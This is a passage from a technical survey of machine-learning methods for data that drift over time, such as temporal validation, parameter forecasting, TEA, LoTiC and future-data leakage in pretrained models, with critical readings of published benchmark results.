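The Wild-Time results allow a rough check of whether accuracy on a random sample of past data (in-distribution accuracy) is a good guide to choosing a method for future data. Choosing the method with the highest in-distribution accuracy on each task selects weight averaging on Yearbook and ERM on the satellite images, which were also the best on future data. On HuffPost it selects weight averaging, which was 0.2 points behind the best method on future data. On arXiv, the task where the choice mattered, it selects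 ERM, which was 4.5 points worse than EWC.

Validating on a random sample of past data can work better than validating on the most recent part, even though the most recent part should resemble the future most. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tabular data (rows of numbers and categories, as in a spreadsheet), uses the earliest data for training, later data for validation and the latest for testing. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that this arrangement did worse than a random split between training and validation data. On TabReD's eight datasets, which include loan defaults, house prices and delivery times, random validation improved the results of 11 methods by an average of 2.17%, measured as the relative change in AUC for classification and in prediction error for tasks with numerical outputs.

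They traced the difference to two causes. First, reserving the newest data for validation keeps it out of training, which leaves a time lag between the training and test data. With the validation and test sets fixed, moving the training data closer in time to the test data improved three representative models by 1.62% on average. Second, the validation data may be much closer in time to the training data than the test data are, which makes validation too easy. Correcting this with the same training and test sets gave a 0.59% improvement.

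Cai and Ye then trained on the newest data and validated on older data, with the validation data about as far before the training data as the test data was after it. The average gain was 2.18%, about the same as with random validation, but the results were more stable. The standard deviation was on average 17% higher than under *TabReD*'s arrangement, compared with 154% higher for random validation. Part of that difference comes from the design, because the figure for random validation includes variation among three random splits as well as among seeds.

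Based on the published scores, almost all of the 1.62% average gain from reducing the lag comes from two of the eight datasets, house prices and shopping offers. The average effect on the other six is close to zero. Cai and Ye identify the same two datasets as the most unevenly sampled over time, so reducing the lag may help mainly when data arrive in bursts.

The choice of validation data, which readers rarely notice, also affected how the methods ranked. Models that predict by looking up similar past rows did worse than tree-based models under *TabReD*'s validation setup, but random validation closed much of the gap.

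*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) studies the same problem theoretically. Like Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm for training data, the paper's method selects how much past data to use without assuming a known rate of drift. It compares two models by directly estimating the difference between their errors, so the effect of a period that is hard for both models largely cancels out.

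None of the text and image comparisons discussed here tests Cai and Ye's lesson directly. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Liu, Miller and colleagues tried an earlier or later validation period. The lag should not arise in Wild-Time, because Yao and colleagues retrained on the whole training set after choosing the settings. That leaves only the bias in validation, which was the smaller effect in the tabular study.

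*Temporal Generalization* comes closest to testing whether later validation data helps choose a method for future data. It tuned a method on a "simulated future", a later stretch of past data that stands in for the real future. The method multiplies the latest model's parameters by a factor α, and the best value on the Wild-Time datasets was 1.0, which leaves the model unchanged. The validation data was later text and images, but the paper tuned only one setting of one method and had no random validation set for comparison. A direct test on arXiv would be to train models with ERM and with fine-tuning on titles up to 2015, then check whether the method that does better on titles from 2016 also does better from 2017 onwards.

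## Comparisons of methods that use the order of time

Fine-tuning on one year after another uses the order of the data, but it leaves the network adapted to the last training year. Temporal domain generalization methods try to learn how the best model changes from period to period and to extrapolate that change without seeing any future data. If θ_1, …, θ_T are the best parameters for the past periods, the aim is to predict θ_(T+h), the best parameters h periods after period T.

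### Continuing the last change

The simplest version repeats the latest change, scaled by a factor α:

θ_(T+1) ≈ θ_T + α(θ_T − θ_(T−1))

Setting α = 0 leaves the latest network unchanged, and setting α = 1 repeats the last change in full. *Temporal Generalization* tested this method on the four Wild-Time tasks, on language modeling and on news summarization. The method consistently did worse than leaving the latest network unchanged.

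An experiment that chose α using future data, which no real user has, suggests why. On news summarization, the best α fluctuated over time, was often below 1 and was sometimes negative, meaning the best step was backwards. In the earlier model, where successive changes have equal variance and correlation ρ, the best α is ρ, so we would expect a negative α if the last change tended to reverse.

Extrapolating parameters is harder for neural networks because many different parameter settings produce the same outputs. If a separate network is trained on each year from a random start, the difference between two of them may come mostly from randomness in training and contain no trend. Starting each year's training from the previous year's parameters keeps the networks close together. In language modeling, this improved every method tested in *Temporal Generalization*, but extrapolation still performed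 worse than the latest network.

### Gradient interpolation

Nasery, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *Training for the Future*, extrapolate the network's output instead of its parameters. Their network takes the date t as an input alongside x, so the output F(x, t) can change over time. A flexible network could learn a separate rule for each training date, however, and behave arbitrarily after the last one. Gradient interpolation (GI) discourages this with an extra term in the loss:

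ℓ(y, F(x, t)) + λ max_δ ℓ(y, F(x, t − δ) + δ · ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t)

The extra term extends the network's output in a straight line from a nearby date t − δ to t, and penalizes the network if the result gives the wrong label. Training searches a fixed window for the δ with the largest loss. The output can still change with the date, but it has to change almost linearly over short periods.

An artificial task with three training dates shows the effect. One cue predicts the label 60%, 70% and 80% of the time on those dates, and 90% of the time on the test date. Each date also has its own cue, which is 99% reliable on that date and useless on every other. A date-aware network trained with ERM relied on these short-lived cues, and its accuracy fell from 99% in training to 49.5% on the test date. GI reached 70.9%, a large improvement, although a rule that used only the first cue would have reached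 90%.

GI had a lower error than ERM on eight of nine real and synthetic datasets when tested on the single period after training. The exception was predicting the popularity of online news, where GI's error was 34.9% and ERM's was 33.8%. Much of the improvement came from giving the network the date, as the error rates on three of the datasets show.

| Dataset | ERM without dates (%) | ERM with dates (%) | GI (%) |
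|---|---|---|---|
| Two rotating crescents of points | 22.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Rotating handwritten digits | 18.6 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Electricity demand, high or low | 23.0 | 18.5 | 16.9 |

The date-aware network trained with ERM alone achieved 97% of the total reduction on the crescents, 76% on the digits and 74% on electricity demand, and the interpolation term accounted for the rest.

Nasery and colleagues designed GI for models that are retrained regularly, and it targets only the near future. For this reason, *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) leaves GI and another method, DRAIN, out of its main comparison on tabular data.

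### Forecasting parameters, features or the final layer

DRAIN forecasts all of a neural network's parameters for the next period, using a recurrent network trained on the sequence of parameters from past periods.

LSSAE forecasts features by combining an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each input, with a model of how the hidden factors behind the data change from one period to the next.

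EvoS and W-Diff leave most of the network unchanged. EvoS forecasts the mean and spread of the features and uses these forecasts to standardize the final layer's input. W-Diff forecasts the final layer's parameters with a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators. Liu, Miller and colleagues argue that adjusting only the end of the network limits what both methods can achieve.

Koodos and FreKoo forecast all the parameters, using the idea from Koopman theory that even a complicated process can follow a linear rule once its state is described in suitable coordinates. Koodos learns such a rule in continuous time, so the periods need not be evenly spaced. FreKoo separates the history of the parameters into slow and fast movements. It extrapolates the slow ones, which should contain trends and cycles, and only smooths the fast ones, which are more likely to be noise. FreKoo needs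 evenly spaced periods, and the user has to choose the boundary between slow and fast movements.

Liu and colleagues reran five of these methods on larger tasks. GI and LSSAE, like ERM, had access to all training years at once. DRAIN, EvoS and W-Diff received the years one at a time, so fine-tuning is the fair baseline for them. The table gives average future accuracy in percent.

| Method | Access to data | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | HuffPost | arXiv | CLEAR-100 |
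|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | All years | 88.46 | 59.76 | 71.50 | 52.38 | 63.19 |
| GI | All years | 96.37 | 50.83 | 66.32 | 49.19 | 51.06 |
| LSSAE | All years | 92.12 | 48.66 | – | – | 39.41 |
| Fine-tuning | One at a time | 94.72 | 53.99 | 71.98 | 52.43 | 55.67 |
| DRAIN | One at a time | 94.71 | 55.05 | 71.75 | 52.07 | 53.16 |
| EvoS | One at a time | 95.53 | 54.64 | 72.36 | 53.15 | 56.09 |
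| W-Diff | One at a time | 95.03 | 55.86 | 72.29 | 53.43 | 51.92 |

GI has the highest Yearbook score in the comparison, but its other scores provide little evidence about how well gradient interpolation works. GI begins with ordinary training and applies the interpolation loss only in a second, fine-tuning stage. Liu and colleagues skipped that stage on the larger tasks because it would have taken hundreds of GPU hours. They did run LSSAE in full, and it still scored 11 points below ERM on the satellite images.

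EvoS beat fine-tuning on all seven tasks, a small but unusually consistent gain of 0.4 to 1.2 points. W-Diff did better than EvoS on the satellite images and worse on the CLEAR photographs. All three sequential methods trailed plain ERM by at least 3.9 points on the satellite images and at least 7.1 points on CLEAR-100, so on those tasks anyone who can keep the old data would do better to train on all of it. On the two text tasks, EvoS and W-Diff beat ERM by about a point.

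### FreKoo++

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, remove FreKoo's need for even spacing and for a manual cut-off. Their method works as follows.

1. Fit a set of network parameters to each past period.
2. Compress each set to 32 numbers with an encoder, which gives a path z(t) through a 32-dimensional space.
3. Describe the path as a sum of 32 simple motions, called modes.
4. Give each mode a weight between 0 and 1, close to 1 if the mode is slow and lasting.
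5. Extend the slow, lasting part to the future date, hold the rest at its last observed value, and decode the sum into a full network.

The sum in step 3 is

z(t) = Re Σ_k a_k e^((σ_k + iω_k)t)

where a_k is the size and direction of mode k, ω_k is how fast it oscillates, and σ_k is how fast it grows or fades. One penalty in training discourages lasting modes from growing, because anything that grows exponentially soon dominates a long forecast. Another shrinks the short-lived modes. If no mode grows, and if the true path really is a sum of such modes, Yu and colleagues prove that the error in the extended part increases at most linearly with the length of the forecast.

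They tested the method on irregularly spaced periods. The table gives error rates in percent for three tasks. For the fourth, predicting flu risk from tweets, it gives AUC on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Method | Crescents | Digits | Yearbook | Flu tweets (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all periods | 13.5 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 54 |
| Latest period only | 55.7 | 74.2 | 11.3 | 54 |
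| Fine-tuning | 51.9 | 57.1 | 11.0 | 52 |
| DRAIN | 53.2 | 59.1 | 10.5 | 57 |
| Koodos | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 71 |
| FreKoo++ | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 72 |

The crescents and digits turn by 18 degrees per unit of time, completing a full turn every 20 units. The training data cover roughly the first 35 units, and the test data cover the remaining 15. Relying on the latest period fails badly because the data keep turning away from it, but every orientation in the test data has already occurred in training. A method that looks for cycles is therefore bound to do well on such data, and flu is also seasonal.

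The portraits are a better test because hairstyles follow no fixed cycle. Over five seeds, FreKoo++'s error was 3.2 points lower than ERM's, a gap of more than six standard errors, so the improvement is probably real. FreKoo++ led Koodos by about two standard errors and NeuralLio, another continuous-time method, by 0.7 points, just over one standard error.

The data also constrain the fit less than the formula suggests. The portraits have 28 training years, so each of the 32 coordinates has 28 observed values, but the 32 modes give it 64 adjustable coefficients. Many different curves could pass through all the observations and then diverge, and the penalties largely determine which one the forecast follows. On the crescents, removing the penalty on short-lived modes raised the error from 1.3% to 6.7%.

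FreKoo++ beat the older FreKoo on five of seven evenly spaced datasets. FreKoo did better on electricity demand (9.2% error against 10.1%) and house prices. Many of the baseline scores match those Nasery and colleagues published in 2021, so Yu and colleagues evidently copied them instead of rerunning the methods.

### Temporal experts averaging

Temporal experts averaging (TEA), from Liu and colleagues, adjusts the whole network but forecasts only which past periods the future will resemble, rather than every parameter.

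1. Train a base network with ERM on all past periods together.
2. Fine-tune it on the latest period, with the penalty from synaptic intelligence to keep the parameters close to where they were. Continue from there to the period before, and so on back to the earliest. The average of five snapshots taken during each period's training becomes that period's "expert".
3. Subtract the base network's parameters from each expert's, and use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the experts differ most. Each expert becomes a point in a space of up to ten dimensions.
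4. Forecast where the next point will lie. A standard time-series model (ARIMA) does this separately for each dimension.
5. Average the experts' parameters, with more weight on experts closer to the forecast.

If d_i is the distance from expert i to the forecast point and d_max is the largest of these distances, the weight of expert i is

α_i = (d_max − d_i)^r / Σ_j (d_max − d_j)^r

The farthest expert always gets zero weight, and a larger r concentrates the weight on the nearest experts. Liu and colleagues used r = 5 for the portraits and the text tasks, r = 1 for the satellite images and r = 0.5 for CLEAR.

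They justify this design by decomposing the expected squared error on future data:

(Σ_i α_i b_i)² + Σ_i α_i² v_i + Σ_(i≠j) α_i α_j c_ij + O(Δ²)

Here b_i is the average amount by which expert i misses the right answer, v_i is how much its prediction varies from one training run to another, and c_ij is the covariance between the predictions of experts i and j. Δ is the largest distance between any expert's parameters and the average. Averaging parameters is nearly the same as averaging predictions only when this distance is small, which is why step 2 includes a penalty.

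Suppose three experts lie at points 0, 2 and 3 on a line and the forecast for the next period is 4, so their distances from the forecast are 4, 2 and 1. With r = 1 the weights are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and with r = 5 they are 0, 0.12 and 0.88. Assume that each expert's bias equals its distance, each variance is 4, each covariance is 1, and Δ is negligible.

| Weights | Squared bias | Variance and covariance | Total error |
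|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.44 | 2.00 | 7.44 |
| r = 1 | 1.96 | 2.56 | 4.52 |
| r = 5 | 1.25 | 3.38 | 4.63 |
| Latest expert only | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

Weighting the experts equally reduces noise the most but includes an outdated expert. Using only the latest expert gives the least bias and the most noise. The best weights are in between, as they were for the random walk.

TEA does not extrapolate as DRAIN and FreKoo++ do. Its weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so in this example the averaged network lies between 0 and 3 and cannot reach the forecast at 4. When the parameters drift steadily in one direction, the latest expert is nearest to the forecast, and TEA amounts to giving recent periods more weight.

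The forecast can also be based on very little data. HuffPost has four training years, so the time-series model must estimate two coefficients and a noise level in each dimension from three year-to-year changes.

### Accuracy compared with ERM

All the scores below are percentages, and the gains are in points.

| Dataset | ERM, average | TEA, average | Gain | ERM, worst period | TEA, worst period | Gain |
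|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.46 | 95.95 | 7.5 | 86.81 | 94.80 | 8.0 |
| FMoW-Time | 59.76 | 62.45 | 2.7 | 49.85 | 52.45 | 2.6 |
| HuffPost | 71.50 | 72.12 | 0.6 | 69.63 | 70.64 | 1.0 |
| arXiv | 52.38 | 55.23 | 2.9 | 49.28 | 52.31 | 3.0 |
| CLEAR-10 | 81.20 | 83.16 | 2.0 | 80.83 | 82.43 | 1.6 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.19 | 66.96 | 3.8 | 62.62 | 66.43 | 3.8 |

TEA's gains are about as large in the worst period as on average, so it mostly raises accuracy by a similar amount in every period and does little to slow the decline. On the satellite images, ERM's accuracy falls by 22.6 points between the first test year and the worst one, and TEA's falls by 23.2. On arXiv, the decline shrinks slightly, from 8.2 points with ERM to 7.0 with TEA.

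The Yearbook gain should be read with the same caution as the other Yearbook results in this rerun, where every method beat ERM. DiWA, which ignores dates, scored 95.36% there, so TEA's advantage over it is only 0.6 points, the same as on HuffPost. On the other tasks, the advantage is 1.7 to 2.4 points. Without a reported spread between seeds, differences of half a point could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues write that TEA beats all the baselines, but GI did slightly better on the portraits, both on average and in the worst period.

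The TEA paper's abstract gives gains of up to 69% over earlier methods for temporal domain generalization. The 69% is a relative gain over LSSAE on CLEAR-100, where LSSAE scored almost 24 points below ERM. TEA's gain over ERM on the same task is 6%.

One printed summary figure is wrong in the other direction. Liu and colleagues report DiWA's mean over all seven tasks (these six and the rotating digits) as 74.77%, but its seven scores average 74.05%. TEA's mean of 75.76% is correct, so TEA leads DiWA by 1.7 points, rather than the 1.0 implied by the printed means.

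### What produces the gains

Liu and colleagues also tested partial and altered versions of TEA. The table gives average future accuracy in percent.

| Version | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | HuffPost | arXiv | CLEAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.46 | 59.76 | 71.50 | 52.38 | 63.19 |
| Latest expert only | 95.42 | 60.49 | 71.33 | 54.57 | 63.16 |
| All experts, equal weights | 95.41 | 60.54 | 71.43 | 53.79 | 66.32 |
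| Snapshots from one ERM run | 94.03 | 60.83 | 71.73 | 53.26 | 66.85 |
| Experts from shuffled periods | 95.47 | 60.85 | – | – | – |
| Reversed weights | 82.95 | – | – | 50.13 | – |
| Full TEA | 95.95 | 62.45 | 72.12 | 55.23 | 66.96 |

Recency explains most of TEA's improvement over ERM on the Yearbook portraits and the arXiv titles. The latest expert alone achieves 93% of that improvement on Yearbook and 77% on arXiv.

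On CLEAR-100, the latest expert is no better than ERM, and TEA's gain comes from averaging. A version without period-specific experts, which averages snapshots from the last pass of a single ERM run, comes within 0.1 points of full TEA. This is consistent with the flat accuracy on CLEAR, where methods have little change over time to exploit.

The satellite images give the best evidence for the full TEA method. It gained 2.7 points there, while the latest expert, equal weights and the ERM snapshots each gained about a point or less. Shuffling the order of the training periods cut TEA's gain to 1.1 points, roughly what DiWA achieves without dates. On Yearbook, shuffling reduced the 7.5-point gain by only half a point. Fine-tuning from the earliest period to the latest scored 61.31% on the satellite images, more than a point below the usual reverse order.

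Reversing the weights, so that the least suitable experts count most, lowered accuracy to 5.5 points below ERM on Yearbook and 2.3 below on arXiv. So the experts do differ in how well they suit the future, and TEA gives more weight to the better ones. But reversing weights that simply declined with age would probably lower accuracy too. None of the published variants uses such weights, so it is unknown how much the forecast adds to a plain preference for recent periods. The full method's advantage of 0.5 to 1.9 points over equal weights includes both effects.

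### Training costs

Liu and colleagues report that TEA takes 1.33 times as long to train as ERM, and W-Diff 81 times as long as fine-tuning. Both figures are averages of the ratios on seven tasks, so they depend heavily on the two smallest, Yearbook and the rotating digits. Ordinary training takes about a minute on each of these. TEA takes twice as long, and W-Diff takes 3 hours on Yearbook and almost 7 on the digits.

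ERM took 15.2 GPU hours in total over the seven tasks, and TEA took 16.3, only 7% more. W-Diff took 202 hours, about 13 times as many as fine-tuning. EvoS, which gained a little on every task, added about 11% to the GPU hours.

Methods that forecast every parameter become impractical much sooner. FreKoo++'s encoder starts with a layer that connects all the parameters to 1,024 units. That is manageable for the small networks Yu and colleagues used, but for DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, that layer would need 68 billion weights. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, start from this problem and propose a method that forecasts only a small core of each update.

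### Why scores from different papers cannot be compared

TEA is 95.95% accurate on future portraits and FreKoo++ is 94.6% accurate, but these figures don't show which method is better because the two papers divide the portraits differently. Neither paper uses the original Wild-Time cut-off.

| Study | Training portraits | Test portraits | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013, by year | 79.50 |
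| Liu and colleagues | 1930–1993 | 1994–2013, in four-year blocks | 88.46 |
| Yu and colleagues | Earliest 28 of 40 sampled years | Latest 12 of the 40 | 91.4 |

ERM's accuracy differs by 12 points between the first and last rows, far more than most methods gain over ERM. A later cut-off shortens the forecast and adds training data. With a cut-off at the end of 1993, the test also leaves out the 1970s and 1980s, which include the years on which Yao and colleagues' networks did worst. The rows also differ in the networks used and the length of training.

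Comparing each method's improvement over ERM in its own paper does not solve the problem. TEA cut ERM's errors on the portraits by 65% and FreKoo++ by 37%. But in the same experiments as TEA, DiWA cut them by 60% without using dates, while IRM, the better of the two general robustness methods that Yu and colleagues tried, cut them by only 3%. ERM may have been a much weaker baseline in one paper than in the other.

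Even the value of favoring recent data depends on the set-up. On portraits from the same collection, fine-tuning on each period in turn beat ERM by 2.5 points in Wild-Time and by 6.3 in Liu and colleagues' rerun, but lost to it by 2.4 in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Ranking TEA and FreKoo++ fairly would require running both on the same split with the same network, alongside DiWA and an average of past networks that simply gives older ones less weight.

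## Large pretrained models on future text and images

Current language models have billions of parameters, and people who adapt one to a single task rarely retrain all of them. They often use a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. It leaves each pretrained matrix W_pre unchanged and adds a correction:

W_pre + BA

If W_pre has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small, often 8. Training changes only B and A. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 8, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

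One could train a separate adapter on each past period and forecast the next one, as DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo do with whole networks. But different adapters can make the same correction. For example, flipping the sign of every number in both B and A leaves BA unchanged, so two periods with identical corrections can have adapters with opposite signs. The forecasting model also has to process every number in the adapter. On one small task, an adapter version of Koodos needed 466 million trainable parameters to forecast about 225,000 adapter parameters.

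### A small matrix that changes with time

In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai and colleagues propose a method called LoTiC. It uses the same B and A for every period and puts the change over time in a small matrix between them:

ΔW(t) = B F_t A

F_t is an r × r matrix, so with r = 8 it has only 64 numbers. In the default version, F_t = exp(tW), where W is a learned r × r matrix and exp is the matrix exponential, I + tW + (tW)²/2 + … . To get a network for a future date, the user sets t to that date.

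Training starts with W at zero, which makes F_t the identity matrix at every date and LoTiC an ordinary adapter. If r is 2 and W has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), F_t is a rotation by the angle a·t, so the correction turns at a steady rate. Other values of W make parts of the correction grow or fade. The formula doesn't prevent growth, which could be a problem in long forecasts.

For LLaMA-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the small matrices add 6,144 trainable parameters, or 0.13% of the adapter's total. Cai and colleagues also prove that adapters stay close to a shared set of directions as training moves from one period to the next, which would justify keeping B and A fixed. However, the theorem assumes that training pulls back any part of an adapter that strays from those directions, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

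### A test where the drift is known

Cai and colleagues made 20 periods of rotating crescents, each turned 18 degrees further than the one before. They trained on the first 15, which cover 0 to 252 degrees, and tested on the last five, from 270 to 342 degrees. This tests extrapolation because no test orientation appears in training, whereas in the version that Yu and colleagues used, the data had already completed a full turn. The table gives the average error, in percent, on the five future periods.

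| Method | DistilBERT (66 million) | Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | LLaMA-3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 18.5 | 23.5 | 21.8 |
| Latest period only | 12.7 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| TEA | 21.8 | 25.6 | 17.3 |
| LoTiC | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

ERM fits one boundary to all 15 orientations, and training on the latest period fits a boundary only to the 252-degree orientation. The adapter version of Koodos was still accurate one period ahead, but then its boundary stopped turning, while LoTiC's kept turning through all five periods.

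The test suits LoTiC unusually well, because exp(tW) can produce a steady rotation like the 18 degrees a year used here. It shows that the method can find and continue a regular pattern, even with a backbone of 8 billion parameters, but headlines do not change this regularly.

### Headlines, paper titles and portraits

For the real tasks, Cai and colleagues used Wild-Time's cut-offs on HuffPost and arXiv, and took a subset of 170,000 arXiv titles spread evenly over the years. They trained on portraits up to 1969 and tested on portraits from 1970 to 2013. For images, they used DINOv2 backbones with 86 million (B) and 300 million (L) parameters. The table gives average future error in percent, over three seeds.

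| Dataset | Backbone | ERM | Incremental fine-tuning | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | DistilBERT | 29.2 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| HuffPost | Qwen3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 27.9 |
| HuffPost | LLaMA-3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| arXiv | DistilBERT | 54.1 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| arXiv | Qwen3 | 53.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| arXiv | LLaMA-3 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Yearbook | DINOv2-B | 13.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
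| Yearbook | DINOv2-L | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 6.1 |

On HuffPost, replacing DistilBERT with LLaMA-3 cut ERM's error by 9.9 points. LoTiC cut it by another 0.3 points, about one standard error, which could be chance. Size alone does not explain the backbone's effect, since Qwen3 is nine times as large as DistilBERT and did slightly worse with ERM.

On arXiv with LLaMA-3, plain fine-tuning on each year in order beat LoTiC by 0.8 points, about five standard errors. With the two smaller backbones, it did worse than ERM. This is the third set of experiments in which how well fine-tuning in date order works on arXiv has depended on the set-up.

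LoTiC's clearest success is on the portraits, where it halved ERM's error with DINOv2-L. Cai and colleagues also report that its error was 37.8% lower than the best baseline's, which puts that baseline's error at about 9.8%. By elimination, this baseline must be the adapter trained only on the latest two years, 1968 and 1969. Using recent data alone therefore achieved about 40% of LoTiC's improvement over ERM.

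The rest depends heavily on the form of F_t. With DINOv2-B, the error was 9.3% for the exponential version, 11.5% for a small network that computes F_t directly from the date, and 12.9% for a recurrent network, not far below the ordinary adapter's 13.8%. Letting B or A change over time, instead of the small matrix, raised the error to between 33% and 52%. Someone using the method in practice would have to choose a version without seeing such results.

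LoTiC also takes longer to train than its parameter count suggests. On the crescents with DistilBERT, training took 82 seconds, compared with 10 for ERM and 150 to 580 for the three methods that forecast the whole adapter. Cai and colleagues show that LoTiC's training time grows with model size at about the same rate as ERM's, but they plot each method's time relative to its own time on the smallest model, so the plot does not show that the two methods take equally long.

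They report no worst-period results for the real tasks, only averages that count each future period equally. They also give no in-distribution error, so it is unclear whether LLaMA-3 narrowed the gap on headlines or was simply more accurate in every year.

### Why TEA did worse than in its own paper

In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the portraits, TEA's error was about two-thirds lower than ERM's. TEA did not improve on ERM here, but the two tests differ in almost every way.

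| | Liu and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Four-layer convolutional network | DINOv2-B or DINOv2-L |
| Trained parameters | Whole network | Adapter and output layer |
| Training portraits | 1930–1993, 16 periods | 1930–1969, 20 periods |
| Test portraits | 1994–2013, 5 periods | 1970–2013, 22 periods |
| Learning rate for the experts, relative to the base network | One half | One tenth |
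| ERM error (%) | 11.5 | 13.8 (B), 12.5 (L) |
| TEA error (%) | 4.1 | 14.4 (B), 13.8 (L) |

The low learning rate is a plausible cause. In the original experiments, most of TEA's gain on portraits came from its latest expert. If the experts' weights barely change from the base network's, their average will perform much like ERM, as it roughly did here. Incremental fine-tuning at the full rate beat ERM with both backbones, so recent portraits were still useful in the new test.

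The adapter may add another problem, because averaging the experts' B and A matrices separately and then multiplying the averages does not give the average of their corrections BA. The difference is small if the experts are close together, but then averaging them also helps little. The longer forecast could matter too. Separating these causes would require running TEA on the new split with its original network, then changing one thing at a time.

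With three seeds, the evidence that TEA is worse than ERM is weak. TEA trails ERM by about one standard error with DINOv2-B and two with DINOv2-L.

### Whether the future was unseen

Cai and colleagues state that they never train on samples from future periods. This is true of the adapters, but other organizations had already trained the public models used as backbones. The HuffPost test covers 2016 to 2018 and the arXiv test 2017 to 2022, while Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025. The training data for both models may include the test headlines, other articles about the same events, or even web pages that show a headline under its section name. DINOv2 dates from 2023, so its training data probably include many photographs with the hairstyles of the test years.

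The drop from 29.2% to 19.3% on HuffPost therefore combines the effects of a larger network, better pretraining and possible exposure to data from the later years, so it doesn't isolate how well a large model handles an unknown future. Comparing methods on one backbone is fairer because they all share any such exposure. But if the backbone was trained on data from the later years, a method for handling drift has less to correct, so LoTiC's 0.3-point gain might have been larger with an older backbone.

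Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, list several routes by which later data can enter a model of scientific text:

- The tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, may have a compact code for a term that became common only later.
- The pretraining text may link words that nobody connected at the time.
- Training on citations may place a paper close to work that cited it years afterwards.

Data filters can also leak future information into training. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) left out a standard quality filter because it was trained on web pages from all periods.

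It is unclear how much such leaks matter for classification. When Luu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict politicians' parties from their tweets, unlabeled text from the test year was a poor substitute for labels from that year. A model pretrained on a large part of the web may gain more, especially if some of the pages contain the labels.

### Models with dated training data

As a cleaner alternative, Gebhart and Funk trained 13 language models from scratch on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages, one for each cut-off year from 2013 to 2025. Each model has 149 million parameters and its own tokenizer, built only from papers and patents up to its cut-off. The researchers dated papers by publication, patents by application and web pages by the year a crawler collected them. On a range of tasks with papers and patents, these models generally did better than earlier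 specialized models with no cut-off, even though the early-year models had less training data.

The 2016 model would suit Wild-Time's arXiv task, which tests on titles from 2017 onwards. Comparing its accuracy on that task with the 2025 model's would give an estimate of the leak, provided both models had trained on similar amounts of text.

Retraining from scratch every year is expensive. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) instead updates one model each year from 2000 onwards, starting from the previous year's version. Its BERT-style models beat StoriesLM, an earlier model that also excludes later text, on every task in a standard test of language understanding. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues had already released a series of dated models and their training data for similar purposes in *Time Machine GPT* (2024).

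Training text can be misdated, so a stated cut-off needs checking. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests its models by asking them to name the winners of US presidential elections. The model with a 1999 cut-off was right about 1992 and wrong about all five later elections in the test. A correct answer about an election after the cut-off would suggest that later text had entered the training data, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that none had. GPT-2 was wrong about one of the four elections before its own cut-off, and the test could easily miss a few misdated pages.

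### Testing CLIP on images newer than its training data

A simpler way to avoid leaks is to test an existing model on data produced after it was trained. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) did this in *TiC-CLIP* with CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by finding the class name that fits it best.

Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on data up to 2020, with newer models of the same kind. The two groups did similarly well on standard image tests, but CLIP was about 8% less accurate at matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022. The gap was larger for captions that mention COVID-19. It did not appear on images from the photo site Flickr.

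The older models fell behind much less on classification. They were only about 1% behind when averaged over the ImageNet classes, but about 4% behind on motor vehicles. Cars change in appearance faster than most animals do, so an average over all classes can hide drift in a few of them.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because some of the newer models were trained on DataComp, which comes from the same pool of web data as the test pairs. Part of their lead may therefore come from familiarity with the source, and different training sets could also explain some of it. Still, it is hard to explain by overall quality alone why OpenAI's models did worse on pairs from 2021–2022 than on pairs from 2014–2016 while the newer models held steady.

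### The cost of keeping a model current

Garg and colleagues then trained their own CLIP models in seven yearly steps from 2016 to 2022, on filtered subsets of a pool of 12.7 billion dated image-caption pairs. They compared against the standard practice of retraining from scratch at every step, with computation proportional to all the data so far. If training on one step's data takes C units of computation, seven rounds of retraining take C + 2C + … + 7C = 28C. Continuing from the last model with a fixed C per step takes 7C, a quarter as much.

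The table shows results for one of the larger versions of the experiment. The middle columns give the percentage of images and captions matched correctly, averaged over test years before, during and after each model's latest training year. The last column gives the final model's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | Relative cost | Earlier years | Same year | Later years | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
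| Continue on new data only | 1 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| Continue on new and old data | 1 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 | 48.9 |
| The same with more computing | 1.5 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 | 53.0 |
| Retrain from scratch every year | 4 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 | 53.6 |

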